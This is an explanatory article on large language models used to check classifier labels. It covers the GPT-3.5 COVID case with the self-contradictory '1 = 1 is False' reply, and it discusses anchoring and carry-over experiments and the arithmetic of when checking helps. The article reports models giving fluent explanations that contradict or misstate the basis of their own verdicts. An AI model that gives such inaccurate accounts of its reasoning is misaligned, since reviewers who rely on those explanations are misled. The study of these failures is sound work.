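# False explanations from language models that check classifier labels, and how earlier context affects their verdicts

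## How a language model checks a classifier's labels

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam. One way to find its mistakes is to give a text and its label to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and ask whether the label is right. The model accepts or rejects the label and gives a reason. Some of its rejections are wrong, and the reasons it gives for them are false but sound confident. In *Balanced and Explainable Social Media Analysis for Public Health*, Jiang, Qiu and colleagues (2023) saw GPT-3.5 reject correct COVID labels in this way and suspected that earlier posts and labels in the prompt were the cause.

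### One post, one label

Suppose a health researcher wants to find posts whose authors report a diagnosis of social anxiety disorder. Label 1 means the author reports a diagnosis, and label 0 means the author does not. A post reads "Finally got my social anxiety diagnosis last spring", and a small classifier gives it label 0. A language model then receives a prompt with instructions, the labelling rules, a few worked examples and, at the end, the post with its label. It replies, "False, because the user reports a diagnosis, so the label should be 1." A model used this way is called a label checker. Its decision to accept or reject the label is the verdict, and the text it gives as its reason is the explanation.

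Jiang and colleagues built their system this way, with GPT-3.5 checking the output of BERT, a much smaller model that they had trained on each task. In their prompt, they limited the explanation to 30 words and told GPT-3.5 to return "True" in most uncertain cases. They describe two ways to handle rejected labels. If there are few, a person reads each post and its explanation and decides. Otherwise, a program changes each rejected label to the other label if the task has two, or to the most common label if it has three.

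Language models are attractive as label checkers mostly because they cost less than the alternatives. Training a large language model for every new health topic is expensive, while a checker needs only a prompt. Human checking is also expensive, and its cost grows in step with the dataset, so *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses language models first to direct people to suspect items. The models can also give a third verdict, "?", for ambiguous items. Language models can check human labels as well as a classifier's. In *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of sentences from US court decisions, a GPT-based check flagged doubtful human labels for manual review, and the number of mislabelled sentences fell by nearly one-fifth. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for unsupported emotion labels in 240 texts.

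The other attraction is that a person can read the model's reasons, which carry some information about whether its label is correct. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) reports that an ordinary classifier, trained only on the explanations a model gave when labelling classroom talk, predicted whether the model's label was correct with 81% accuracy.

### Precision, recall and F1

Most of these studies report precision, recall and F1. Suppose 20 of 100 posts report a diagnosis, and a classifier puts label 1 on 25 posts and is right about 15 of them. Precision is the share of its 1s that are right, which is 15/25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the real diagnoses that it finds, which is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here, and it is low if either is low. A label checker looks for wrong labels, so its recall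 is the share of wrong labels that it rejects, and its precision is the share of the labels it rejects that are wrong.

By these measures, a checker's value depends heavily on the task. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini beat hand-written rules at spotting products listed under the wrong brand (F1 0.833 against 0.721), a task where it helps to know which brands belong together. It only matched a count of shared words at deciding whether two listings describe the same product. In *Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025), a single language model looking for wrong labels got an F1 of only 0.48, while the full system, a group of models that vote with the help of a structured database about the items, reached 0.99.

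### How the model writes a verdict

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens before it, which Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, write as

P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the step. Everything before the next token is the context. For a label checker, the context includes the instructions, the rules, the worked examples, any earlier posts, the post under review, its label, and whatever the model has already written in reply. The model processes the post under review together with the rest of this text. An instruction to consider only the last post is also part of the context, and it may not work.

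The model's own words are also part of its context. If the reply opens with "False", the explanation that follows depends on that verdict. If the model reasons first, the verdict depends on the reasoning, and this can change the results greatly. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, asked six models whether a reviewer's criticism of a draft was correct, in cases that depended on what the word "previous" referred to. A model that ignored the content would score 0.5 on average. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest reasoning setting. The test used only ten base scenarios, written to be confusing, so we probably can't infer much about ordinary posts from the size of that gain.

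### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one, and later writers extended it to false statements about the world. A recent survey, *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), covers content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated.

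Liu and colleagues argue that "hallucination" means little unless one specifies what the output should be checked against. If a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a model that answers "he is fictional and has no address" is wrong about the passage but right about the world. For a label checker, the reference is the post together with the labelling rules. A checker hallucinates if it writes "the user never mentions a diagnosis" about the post above, but not if it believes an author who is lying. Liu and colleagues count only claims that are false according to the reference, while Chaturvedi and colleagues also count claims that nothing supports. The wider definition suits label checking better, because an invented detail can lead a checker to reject a correct label even if nothing in the post contradicts that detail. A hallucinated explanation, then, is a fluent explanation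 that is false, self-contradictory or unsupported by the text being checked.

A model's verdict on a label and its explanation of that verdict can each be wrong without the other being wrong. Most of the measurements come from a related task, in which a model judges other models' answers and explains its choice.

A wrong verdict often has a coherent explanation. For a label checker, the wrong verdict that matters most here is the false rejection, in which the model judges a correct label to be wrong. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave people the explanations that models had written when choosing between two answers, without showing them the answers. When the model's choice disagreed with the human label, readers could infer the model's choice from 87% of the explanations and the human's choice from 2%. So an explanation that fits its verdict is no evidence that the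 verdict is right. Only one person had labelled each pair, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may be reasonable disagreements.

A correct verdict can also come with a bad explanation, and scoring only the verdicts won't reveal it. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in one of two answers and asked seven models to pick the better answer. On hard items, the share of correct verdicts whose explanation identified the relevant error or point of comparison ranged from 44% to 92% across models. The samples were small (the interval for the weakest model runs from 11% to 78%), and an explanation that misses the point may be vague rather than false.

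Some explanations contradict their own verdict, as when GPT-3.5 rejected a correct label on the ground that "1=1 is False". These seem to be rare in newer models. In Ekekezie's experiment, the stated reasoning rested on the correct reading in 34 of 2,383 wrong verdicts. They are also the easiest to catch, because a program can compare the label that the explanation supports with the verdict. This comparison can't detect a false explanation that agrees with its verdict.

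### Four routes into a verdict

Material other than the post and the rules can reach a verdict by four routes:

- The label attached to the item. The checker sees the classifier's answer before it gives its own, and may drift towards it. This pull is called anchoring.
- Worked examples. Solved cases in the prompt teach the task, but they also bring their own topics, wording and mix of labels.
- Other items in a batch. To save money, people often put several posts into one prompt and collect all the verdicts in one reply.
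- Earlier turns of a conversation. If the posts go in one after another in the same chat, each verdict has all the previous posts, labels and verdicts in front of it.

A checker free of these influences would meet an independence condition:

P(verdict | item) = P(verdict | item, other material),

with the same instructions on both sides. Carry-over is a failure of this condition that comes from other items, labels or verdicts in the context. It is assimilation if it moves the verdict towards earlier ones and contrast if it moves the verdict away from them. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested a version of the condition for numerical scores, asking whether a text's average score stays the same when the prompt also mentions an earlier score, and for seven of eight models it did not.

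The condition concerns probabilities, and a model can give different verdicts on two identical runs, so a single changed verdict does not show that the condition has been violated. The condition needs rewording for the attached label, because the right verdict depends on which label is under review. The class that the model would assign to the post should stay the same whichever label is attached. Worked examples are meant to change verdicts by making the rules clearer, but two sets of examples that illustrate the same rules should not lead to different verdicts. A checker can also satisfy the condition and still be inaccurate, for example by rejecting every label.

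The direct way to keep earlier items from affecting a verdict is to use a fresh context, a separate call that holds the instructions and one item. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) treats a new context window as essential when a model judges a reworded text, because the model's earlier prediction would otherwise bias the new one. A fresh context removes the influence of earlier turns and of other items in a batch, but the attached label and the worked examples stay in the prompt unless someone takes them out.

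### When checking makes labels worse

A checker that judges 90% of labels correctly can still lower a classifier's accuracy. Suppose the classifier is 95% accurate, so 50 of its 1,000 labels are wrong. If the checker rejects 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones, it rejects 45 wrong labels and 95 right ones. Flipping every rejected label would leave 100 wrong labels, made up of the 95 that were right before and the 5 errors the checker missed, and accuracy would fall to 90%. Only 45 of the 140 rejections are correct, a precision of 0.32. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong labels, the same checker would have a precision of 0.90.

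For the general case, let e be the share of labels that are wrong, r the share of wrong labels that the checker rejects, and f the share of right labels that it rejects. With two labels and automatic flipping,

accuracy afterwards = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·r.

Accuracy beforehand was 1 − e. Subtracting gives a change of e·r − (1 − e)·f, so flipping helps only if

e·r > (1 − e)·f, or equivalently r/f > (1 − e)/e.

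With 5% of labels wrong, the right-hand side is 19, so the checker must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one. The checker in the example is only 9 times as likely. If it still caught 90% of the errors, its false-rejection rate would have to be below about 4.7%. In other words, more than half of all rejections must be justified. With three or more possible labels, the requirement is stricter, because a justified rejection doesn't fix the label if the replacement is also wrong.

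Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the same formula for models that review their own answers, with 1 − f as the chance of keeping a right answer and r as the chance of fixing a wrong one. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers and fixed 23.9% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama3-8B, a much weaker model, kept only 91.7% of its right answers, but its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1% because it had far more errors to fix and fixed 44.9% of them. Rewording the prompt mostly improved one rate and worsened the other. When Yang and colleagues urged Llama3-8B to look for mistakes, it fixed more wrong answers but also changed more right ones to wrong. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the formula to repeated rounds, assuming both rates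 stay constant. Under that assumption, the checker in the example would leave accuracy at 90% however many times it ran.

What does help is to check only where errors are common, which raises e. Khademi, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *CHAAI@SMM4H'24*, looked for tweets by parents about their own child's asthma, autism or similar condition. They used GPT-4's answer only where the classifier's confidence was below 0.9. (Their prompt contained the tweet and not the classifier's label, so GPT-4 was labelling afresh.) On 389 tweets the scores were:

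| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.921 | 0.956 | 0.938 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.777 | 0.956 | 0.857 |
| Classifier, with GPT-4 on uncertain tweets | 0.949 | 0.963 | 0.956 |

GPT-4 was the worse labeller overall and still improved the result, since among the uncertain tweets its corrections outnumbered its new mistakes.

If a person reviewed every label the model rejected and always decided correctly, they would read 140 posts instead of 1,000 and bring accuracy to 99.5%. But they would also read the model's 140 explanations, 95 of which argue for a false conclusion, and a reviewer in a hurry may well accept some of those.

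When rejected labels are flipped automatically, even a little carry-over can make the checker break more labels than it repairs. On the same 1,000 labels, a checker that catches 90% of the errors and falsely rejects 4% of the right labels repairs 45 and breaks 38. If earlier posts in the context raise the false-rejection rate to 6%, it breaks 57, and a net gain of 7 correct labels becomes a net loss of 12.

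## GPT-3.5 rejecting correct COVID labels (2023)

The rejected COVID labels come from ALEX, a system that Jiang and colleagues at the University of Queensland built for a 2023 competition and presented that November at a database conference in Melbourne. Their paper is mostly about raising classification scores and covers the false rejections in two paragraphs and one figure. They also make a claim there about the cause, and the rest of the paper has enough detail to test part of it.

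### The tasks and the classifiers

The organisers of Social Media Mining for Health 2023 gave teams labelled posts to train on, then ranked their programs on posts whose labels they kept back. The Queensland team entered three of the tasks:

- Task 1 used tweets. Label 1 means that the author reports a COVID-19 diagnosis, and label 0 means that the author does not.
- Task 2 used tweets that mention a medical therapy, with labels for negative, neutral and positive sentiment. Neutral is label 1 and by far the most common.
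- Task 4 used Reddit posts. Label 1 means that the author reports a diagnosis of social anxiety disorder.

The team trained a variant of BERT for each task. For Task 1 they used CT-BERT, a model already trained on tweets about COVID, and for the other two they used BERTweet, a model trained on tweets in general.

Fewer than one in five of the tweets collected for Task 1 report a diagnosis, so a classifier can be right most of the time while missing many of them. Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by what they call balanced training. A program made altered copies of posts from the rarer classes, and the team then resampled the data until every class was the same size. They also changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

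loss = −(1/n) Σ [λ·y·log ŷ + (1 − y)·log(1 − ŷ)]

Here y is the true label, ŷ is the probability the classifier gives to label 1, and n is the number of posts. They set λ to 2 in Tasks 1 and 4, so missing a real diagnosis carries twice the penalty of an equally confident false alarm. In Task 2, errors on the two rarer sentiments carry twice the penalty of errors on neutral tweets.

Balanced training raised the F1 (out of 100) for label 1 from 93.11 to 94.97 in Task 1, from 85.61 to 86.17 in Task 2 and from 85.42 to 86.64 in Task 4. It probably also made the classifiers assign the rarer labels slightly too often, which a label checker could correct by removing the surplus labels.

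### The checking prompt

Jiang and colleagues print the social anxiety version of their prompt. It first assigns GPT-3.5 the role of a "highly intelligent and accurate social anxiety explainable system". It then instructs the model to decide whether the label at the end of a text is true or false under the rules that follow, which the competition supplied. The first rule covers users who explicitly report a diagnosis, such as "I've been diagnosed with SA".

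The team wrote worked examples by hand and placed them after the rules. They print only one, in which the text is "I've had SAD" and the attached label is 0. The sample answer starts with "False", explains that the user explicitly said he has social anxiety, and ends "So should be Label 1 but the given label is 0."

The prompt then sets the form of the reply, a "True" or "False" with step-by-step reasoning, and warns GPT-3.5 to be careful about returning "False". The post and the classifier's label come last. In the paper's notation the whole step is

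explanation = LLM(Prompt(x, ŷ)),

where x is one post and ŷ is now the label that the classifier gave it. Nothing in this formula stands for earlier posts.

After GPT-3.5 replied, a program changed rejected labels from 1 to 0 in Tasks 1 and 4, and from 0 to 1 in Task 2.

### "1 = 1 is False"

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the failure with two replies from the COVID task. Both replies are about the same post, "I am diagnosed with COVID", and only the attached label differs.

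GPT-3.5 answered "False" whether the attached label was 0 or 1, and both times it added that the label should be 1. Its rejection of label 0 was justified, and it explained that the original was 0 and finished with "1 = 0 is False". When it rejected label 1, it said that the original was 1 and finished with "1 = 1 is False".

In the second reply, GPT-3.5 worked out the correct label for the post and read the attached label correctly. Only the verdict at the start and the equation at the end are wrong. The two replies have identical wording except for the digit for the original label, which appears twice. This wording makes sense only when a rejection is justified, because the correct label and the given label then differ and an equation between them is false.

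The team didn't report how many correct labels GPT-3.5 rejected, or how many of those rejections came with a false explanation, so readers can judge the scale of the problem only from the scores.

### What checking did to the scores

The team had GPT-3.5 check every label from the classifier in one setup and only one class of label in the other (the 1s in Tasks 1 and 4 and the 0s in Task 2). The table gives F1 for label 1, with accuracy in brackets, on the validation posts (posts with known labels that the team did not train on).

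| Task | Classifier alone | GPT-3.5 checks every label | GPT-3.5 checks one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, COVID diagnosis | 94.97 (96.71) | 87.76 (89.33) | 93.24 (95.11) |
| 2, therapy sentiment | 86.17 (74.34) | 75.89 (71.94) | 89.13 (77.84) |
| 4, social anxiety | 86.64 (87.94) | 79.11 (81.32) | 88.17 (89.84) |

Jiang, Qiu and colleagues (2023) report in *UQ at #SMM4H 2023* that having GPT-3.5 check every label lowered scores on all three tasks. Checking only one class of labels improved scores on Tasks 2 and 4 but still lowered them on Task 1, the COVID task, so the team left GPT-3.5 out of their COVID entry. On the hidden test posts, ALEX scored 94.3 in Task 1 and came first in Tasks 2 and 4, with scores of 77.84 and 87.15.

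Task 1 was the hardest to improve because only 3.29% of the classifier's labels were wrong. If a model checked every label and its rejections were flipped automatically, it would have to be about 29 times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one to break even, compared with about 7 times in Task 4.

The accuracies also limit the possible number of false rejections. When GPT-3.5 checked every COVID label, accuracy fell by 7.38 percentage points, so it must have rejected at least 7.38 correct labels per 100 tweets. Only 3.29 labels per 100 were wrong to begin with, so even if it corrected all of them, it rejected at most 10.67 correct ones. It therefore rejected about 8% to 11% of the correct labels, despite an instruction to accept most uncertain ones.

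These limits are only as good as the reported scores, and the Task 1 scores do not fit together. F1 and accuracy between them determine the share of all posts that correctly carry label 1:

share = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1)), with both scores written as fractions.

This gives 31% for the classifier alone and 34% after GPT-3.5 had checked the 1s. But GPT-3.5 could only turn 1s into 0s, which cannot add correct 1s, so the two pairs of scores can't come from the same set of predictions before and after checking. The accuracies also don't match whole numbers of the 400 validation tweets. Averaging over several runs would explain the fractional tweet counts, but the paper doesn't mention any averaging. I trust the direction of the changes in the table more than their size.

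In Task 2, a rejected label 1 would stay a 1 under the flipping rule, and the team don't explain what they did with such labels when GPT-3.5 checked every label.

### The suspected cause

Jiang and colleagues looked through the false rejections and suspected that words repeated earlier in the context, such as "COVID", had misled GPT-3.5. They suggested that when the preceding input indicates COVID and has label 0, GPT-3.5 is more likely to carry this over to the next input and disregard that input's real label.

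This was a guess based on reading the failures. They did not check the same posts with and without earlier posts in the context, or compare how often GPT-3.5 failed after a post labeled 0 and after a post labeled 1.

The pattern they noticed is weak evidence without a comparison with the correct verdicts. The organisers had collected the Task 1 tweets by searching for words about COVID testing, diagnosis and hospital stays, so if earlier tweets were in the context at all, they mentioned COVID before correct verdicts as well as false ones. A preceding label 0 is just as uninformative, because more than four in five tweets in the task have that label. In a random order, most tweets follow a 0 regardless of GPT-3.5's verdict.

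Perhaps "indicates the presence of COVID" refers only to posts that report a diagnosis but have label 0. Such posts are classifier errors and make up at most 3.29% of tweets, so the preceding post would rarely be one. However, the printed worked example also pairs a text that reports the condition with a label of 0. If the COVID prompt had a matching example, every check came after a text mislabeled in this way.

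It is also unclear whether the context included earlier posts. The formula and the printed prompt both show one post and one label per prompt. A program that calls GPT-3.5 has to send the whole context each time, so earlier posts are absent unless the program sends them again. But the phrases "preceding input" and "subsequent input" suggest a running conversation, as when someone pastes one post after another into the same ChatGPT window. The team released their code, which may show how they built each request, but it would not include replies collected by hand in a chat window.

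In any case, the published reply doesn't fit the mechanism well. If GPT-3.5 had carried over a 0 as the attached label, we would expect it to misreport the original label as 0. If it had carried over the idea that COVID posts deserve a 0, we would expect "should be Label 0", but it did neither. The bad reply and the good one share the word "False" and the sentences after it. If anything carried over, it was more likely a verdict and its phrasing than a label.

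### Repetition in training and repetition in context

The team cite one source for the claim that earlier input can bias a language model, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021). But that paper is about repetition in training data, not in earlier input. Training, which sets a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds to any text), ends before anyone writes a prompt.

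Lee and colleagues searched four standard text collections for duplicates. In C4, a large collection of web pages, one 61-word sentence of advice on wedding design appeared 61,036 times. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, and had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt. They counted a token as memorised if it was part of a 50-token run that appears word for word in the training data. After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the tokens written by the model trained on the original C4 were memorised, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for the other two models.

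When prompted with the first 32 tokens of a training text that had near-copies elsewhere in the collection, the model trained on the original data reproduced the continuation exactly or almost exactly more than 40% of the time.

Repeated text in training makes a model more likely to recite that text, and something similar might lie behind the COVID rejections. GPT-3.5 had presumably seen a great deal of writing about COVID in training, but any bias from that would be in its parameters. It would affect a tweet checked alone as much as a tweet with fifty others before it, and clearing the context would not help. Repetition in the context, by contrast, leaves the parameters unchanged and influences only the replies written after it, so a fresh context removes its effect.

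Researchers can measure the effects of training data and context separately. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the opening of a training passage and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Models were more likely to do so for passages that occurred more often in the training data. With the model and its training data fixed, a longer opening also made an exact match more likely. A six-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450.

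The second result does concern context, but that context was the beginning of the same memorised passage, whereas the earlier posts a label checker sees are separate items. Neither study had a model judge anything. The work by Lee and colleagues is at best an analogy for the COVID diagnosis. The diagnosis could still be correct, since repetition in a prompt may well have its own effects, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments that vary the prompt.

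### Other explanations for the same reply

GPT-3.5 may have copied the format of the worked example. The sample answer in the printed prompt gives "False", then the correct label, then the given label. The bad COVID reply has the same three parts in the same order, and states both labels correctly. If GPT-3.5 had learned to answer in this format, it could have used it even when the two labels matched. The printed prompt is for social anxiety, so this explanation assumes that the team wrote the COVID examples in the same style. That is reasonable because they describe one prompt design for all tasks.

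This kind of copying would still be carry-over, because a solved item in the context changes the verdict on another item. But starting a fresh context for each post would not prevent it, because every prompt includes the worked example.

The order of the reply may also have contributed, because GPT-3.5 had to give its verdict before any reasoning. Once it had answered "False" about a post that deserved a 1 and was labeled 1, "1 = 1 is False" was almost the only way to reconcile the verdict with the label. This accounts for the absurd explanation but doesn't explain why the reply began with "False".

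Jiang and colleagues also noticed that in Tasks 1 and 4, GPT-3.5 tended to treat posts as positive regardless of the facts. A bias towards label 1 leads a checker to reject correct 0s, and most COVID tweets are correctly labelled 0, so this bias may well explain most of the damage when GPT-3.5 checked everything. It can't explain "1 = 1 is False", because a checker with this bias should be especially likely to accept a 1.

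If the scores are roughly right, that reply was not an isolated case. When GPT-3.5 checked only the 1s in Task 1, accuracy fell by 1.6 points, so it must have rejected more correct 1s than wrong ones. The paper attributes the fall to the difficulty of finding the few remaining false positives, but missing them would not by itself lower accuracy.

The wording of the instructions had a larger effect than anything the team attribute to earlier posts. In a separate comparison, one prompt led GPT-3.5 to treat the task as regression, predicting a number instead of choosing a class. F1 in the COVID task was 53.39 with this prompt and 93.24 with the normal one. The two prompts differed in more than one respect (one asked for reasons, the other for step-by-step reasoning), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a single phrase. It does show that changing the fixed part of the prompt can greatly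 lower F1 even when the tweets stay the same.

### Why checking one class does not settle the cause

The team's remedy was to have GPT-3.5 check only one class. They reasoned that if every input has the same label, a different label can't carry over from one input to the next. In all three tasks, the scores were higher than when GPT-3.5 checked all classes, which could be read as support for the team's diagnosis.

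The scores should improve under nearly any explanation when GPT-3.5 checks only the 1s, because it has far fewer chances to make a mistake. Take 1,000 tweets on which a classifier gets 960 labels right, 160 of them 1s and 800 of them 0s. Suppose a checker rejects 5% of correct labels at random, with no influence from earlier posts. It wrongly rejects 48 labels if it checks everything but only 8 if it checks just the 1s, a five-sixths reduction with no change in its reliability. In the COVID task, the loss of accuracy shrank by a similar proportion, from 7.4 points to 1.6.

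If GPT-3.5 leans towards label 1, the improvement should be even larger, because the restriction removes the checks where that lean does harm. Copying from the worked example would also lead to an improvement, because fewer checks mean fewer copied rejections.

The gains in Tasks 2 and 4 can also be explained without carry-over. The classifiers made more errors in those tasks, and balanced training had probably pushed some of those errors into the class that GPT-3.5 checked, so its rejections were more likely to be correct.

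In the one-class COVID run, every tweet that GPT-3.5 saw had label 1, so no earlier tweet could have supplied a 0. If zeros from earlier tweets had caused GPT-3.5 to reject correct 1s, those rejections should have stopped, but the fall in accuracy suggests that they continued. The only zeros left in the context would have been in the instructions, the rules and the worked examples. This is evidence against the specific mechanism in the paper, but not against carry-over in general, because an earlier "False" could still have made another more likely if the tweets shared a conversation.

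Jiang and colleagues also suggest using a stronger model, such as GPT-4, or better prompts, but they tested neither against these hallucinations. Success with either would not have shown the cause, for the same reason that the one-class remedy did not: a more accurate checker makes fewer mistakes of every kind. Testing whether earlier tweets matter would require using the same correctly labelled tweets and the same prompt, and changing only the tweets that come before.

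## Showing the checker the classifier's label

Anchoring to the classifier's label should make a checker accept too many labels, so it can't explain why GPT-3.5 rejected correct COVID labels. But it does affect whether checking is worthwhile. A checker that sees the label may miss errors it would otherwise have found, but it may also accept correct labels it would otherwise have wrongly rejected.

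### A wrong label on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues, who work at the messaging company Infobip, measured the harm that showing the label can do. They used 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. Each message had a human label: "compliant", "drifting" or "shaft" (prohibited content). The original classifier, Meta's small open model Llama-3-8B, got 219 of the 441 right (49.66%). The team then had GPT-4.1, a much stronger model from OpenAI, judge the messages again, with and without an earlier label in the prompt. The prompt gave this label as background information. A label checker has to judge the label itself, so it may react somewhat differently.

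Llama had mislabelled 222 messages. When GPT-4.1 judged them without seeing Llama's label, it corrected 48 (21.62%). When it saw the label, it corrected only 25 (11.26%) and gave the same wrong label as Llama to 181, up from 146. It corrected 51 when the prompt mentioned a revision but left out the label, so the mention alone made almost no difference.

Llama labeled the other 219 messages correctly, so its labels couldn't show whether a wrong label would change a correct judgment by GPT-4.1. To test this, the team picked one of the two incorrect labels at random for each message and presented it to GPT-4.1 as the earlier label. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these messages correctly without a label (76.26%) and 150 with the incorrect label (68.49%). The 95% interval for the drop is 3.2 to 12.3 percentage points. Of the 167 correct judgments, 17 changed to the incorrect label GPT-4.1 was shown.

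The prompt with the label also contained other new material, and Kapetanovic and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect. But general extra material should not make GPT-4.1 prefer one wrong label to the other. Its answers matched the planted label 25 times without the label in the prompt and 41 times with it, while matches with the other wrong label went from 27 to 28. Because the planted label was chosen at random from the two wrong ones, the label itself probably caused most of the increase.

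Llama's real errors swayed GPT-4.1 much more often than the planted ones. When GPT-4.1 saw Llama's label, at least 23 of the 48 corrections disappeared, nearly half, compared with a tenth of the correct judgments under planted labels. This would be expected if Llama's errors were plausible mistakes, mostly on hard messages, since a random wrong label on an easy message is often absurd. The result also fits an earlier experiment by Owusu and Feldman, which *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises. In that experiment, models with low confidence were open to anchors even when their answers were right, and models that were confidently wrong could resist them. If this explanation is right, a displayed label has most influence on the doubtful items, where a second opinion would be most useful.

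### From planted labels to ordinary use

When GPT-4.1 saw no earlier label, it got 48 + 167 = 215 of the 441 messages right, compared with Llama's 219. Although GPT-4.1 is more capable in general, it was no better at this task than the classifier it was supposed to correct. But the two models were right about different messages, so combining them well could give better results than using either alone.

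It is tempting to add up the results with the label in the same way, which gives 25 + 150 = 175. But that total describes a run in which every displayed label is wrong. In ordinary use, the 219 messages that Llama labelled correctly would come with their correct labels, and any pull towards those labels would help. The team did not test this. The total for ordinary use is

25 + k,

where k is the number of those 219 messages that GPT-4.1 gets right when it sees the correct label. Showing the label would beat hiding it if k were at least 191, and would beat leaving Llama's labels alone if k were at least 195.

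The messages that Llama mislabelled allow a rough estimate of k. GPT-4.1 disagreed with Llama on 76 of them when it could not see the label, and showing the label removed 35 of those disagreements. If correct labels removed the same share of its 52 disagreements on the other messages, k would be about 191 and the total about 216. Showing the label would then leave accuracy almost unchanged but halve the number of errors that GPT-4.1 corrects. Correct labels could easily have a stronger effect than this assumes, since the messages themselves support them.

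Reitich (2026) argues more generally in *Correction and Corruption* that the rates at which a model fixes and breaks answers are specific to the task and its inputs, and do not carry over when the inputs change. In one test, a model revised 357 programs that already worked. It broke 28 when it had only the program and 100 when it also had material written by another model. By the same reasoning, one can't use the planted-label result as the false-rejection rate of a checker that sees real labels.

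The sample is another reason for caution. None of the 219 messages that Llama got right was labelled "compliant", so either the sample had very few compliant messages or Llama got every one of them wrong. A working compliance system presumably sees far more compliant messages. Llama was also right only half the time, which left an unusual number of errors to find.

### Earlier scores

Kapetanovic and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment with numerical scores. They set 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and had GPT-5.2 write one competent but unexceptional answer to each. Eight models then scored these answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One prompt had no history, while another presented the answer as a revision and included its attempt number and a score attributed to an earlier judge. This score was a random number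 below 3.99, so it carried no information about the answer.

Of 192,000 calls, 185,271 produced a usable score. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included the block. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pass rate also fell by 22 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. Within the Llama family, the smallest model had a clear drop and the two larger ones had little or none, so size did not predict the effect.

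This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of replies. The replies came from scoring the same 20 texts repeatedly, so the averages are very precise for those texts but much less informative about others. Besides giving an earlier score, the block implied that the answer had failed before. A model might mark the answer down for that reason, without being drawn to the number. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so both explanations predict lower scores.

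The team's closer tests of GPT-4.1 gave mixed results on whether the earlier score pulls the new one towards it. On one piece of creative writing, the block moved nearly all the probability from a score of 5 to a score of 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. A pull towards the number should have been stronger at 1.0. On one summary, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. The compliance data are therefore better evidence of a pull towards a specific earlier answer, even though there are far fewer of them.

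Other information about an item can also change how a model judges it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five models compared pairs of summaries written by the same language model. One summary in each pair was labelled as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older kind of system. The labels moved 29% to 51% of the probability to the verdict they favoured, compared with unlabelled pairs.

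The direction of the drift may depend on the model, so other checkers may not move towards the displayed label as GPT-4.1 did. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), six models rated the same answers with and without seeing what other people had supposedly said about the question. Seeing these comments moved different models' ratings in opposite directions.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

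Kapetanovic and colleagues tried adding either an instruction for GPT-4.1 to analyse the item step by step before judging it, or a warning. In the scoring version, the warning includes the words "Disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata." The table shows how many compliance messages GPT-4.1 got right under each prompt.

| Prompt | Llama's 222 errors, no label shown | Llama's 222 errors, wrong label shown | Other 219 messages, no label shown | Other 219 messages, planted label shown |
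|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 48 | 25 | 167 | 150 |
| Step by step | 82 | 50 | 149 | 137 |
| Warning | 66 | 50 | 163 | 163 |

Step-by-step reasoning did not stop the label from influencing GPT-4.1. On Llama's errors, showing the label reduced the number of corrections by 32, compared with 23 under the normal prompt. On the other messages, 20 of 149 correct judgments changed to the planted label, and the total number of correct answers fell by 12, compared with 17 under the normal prompt, a difference well within chance.

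The warning worked better. Showing a planted label no longer lowered accuracy on the 219 messages, and only 7 of 163 correct judgments changed to that label. The measured change in accuracy was zero, but the interval includes a loss of 5 points. The warning helped only partly on Llama's errors, where GPT-4.1 still made 16 fewer corrections when it saw the wrong label.

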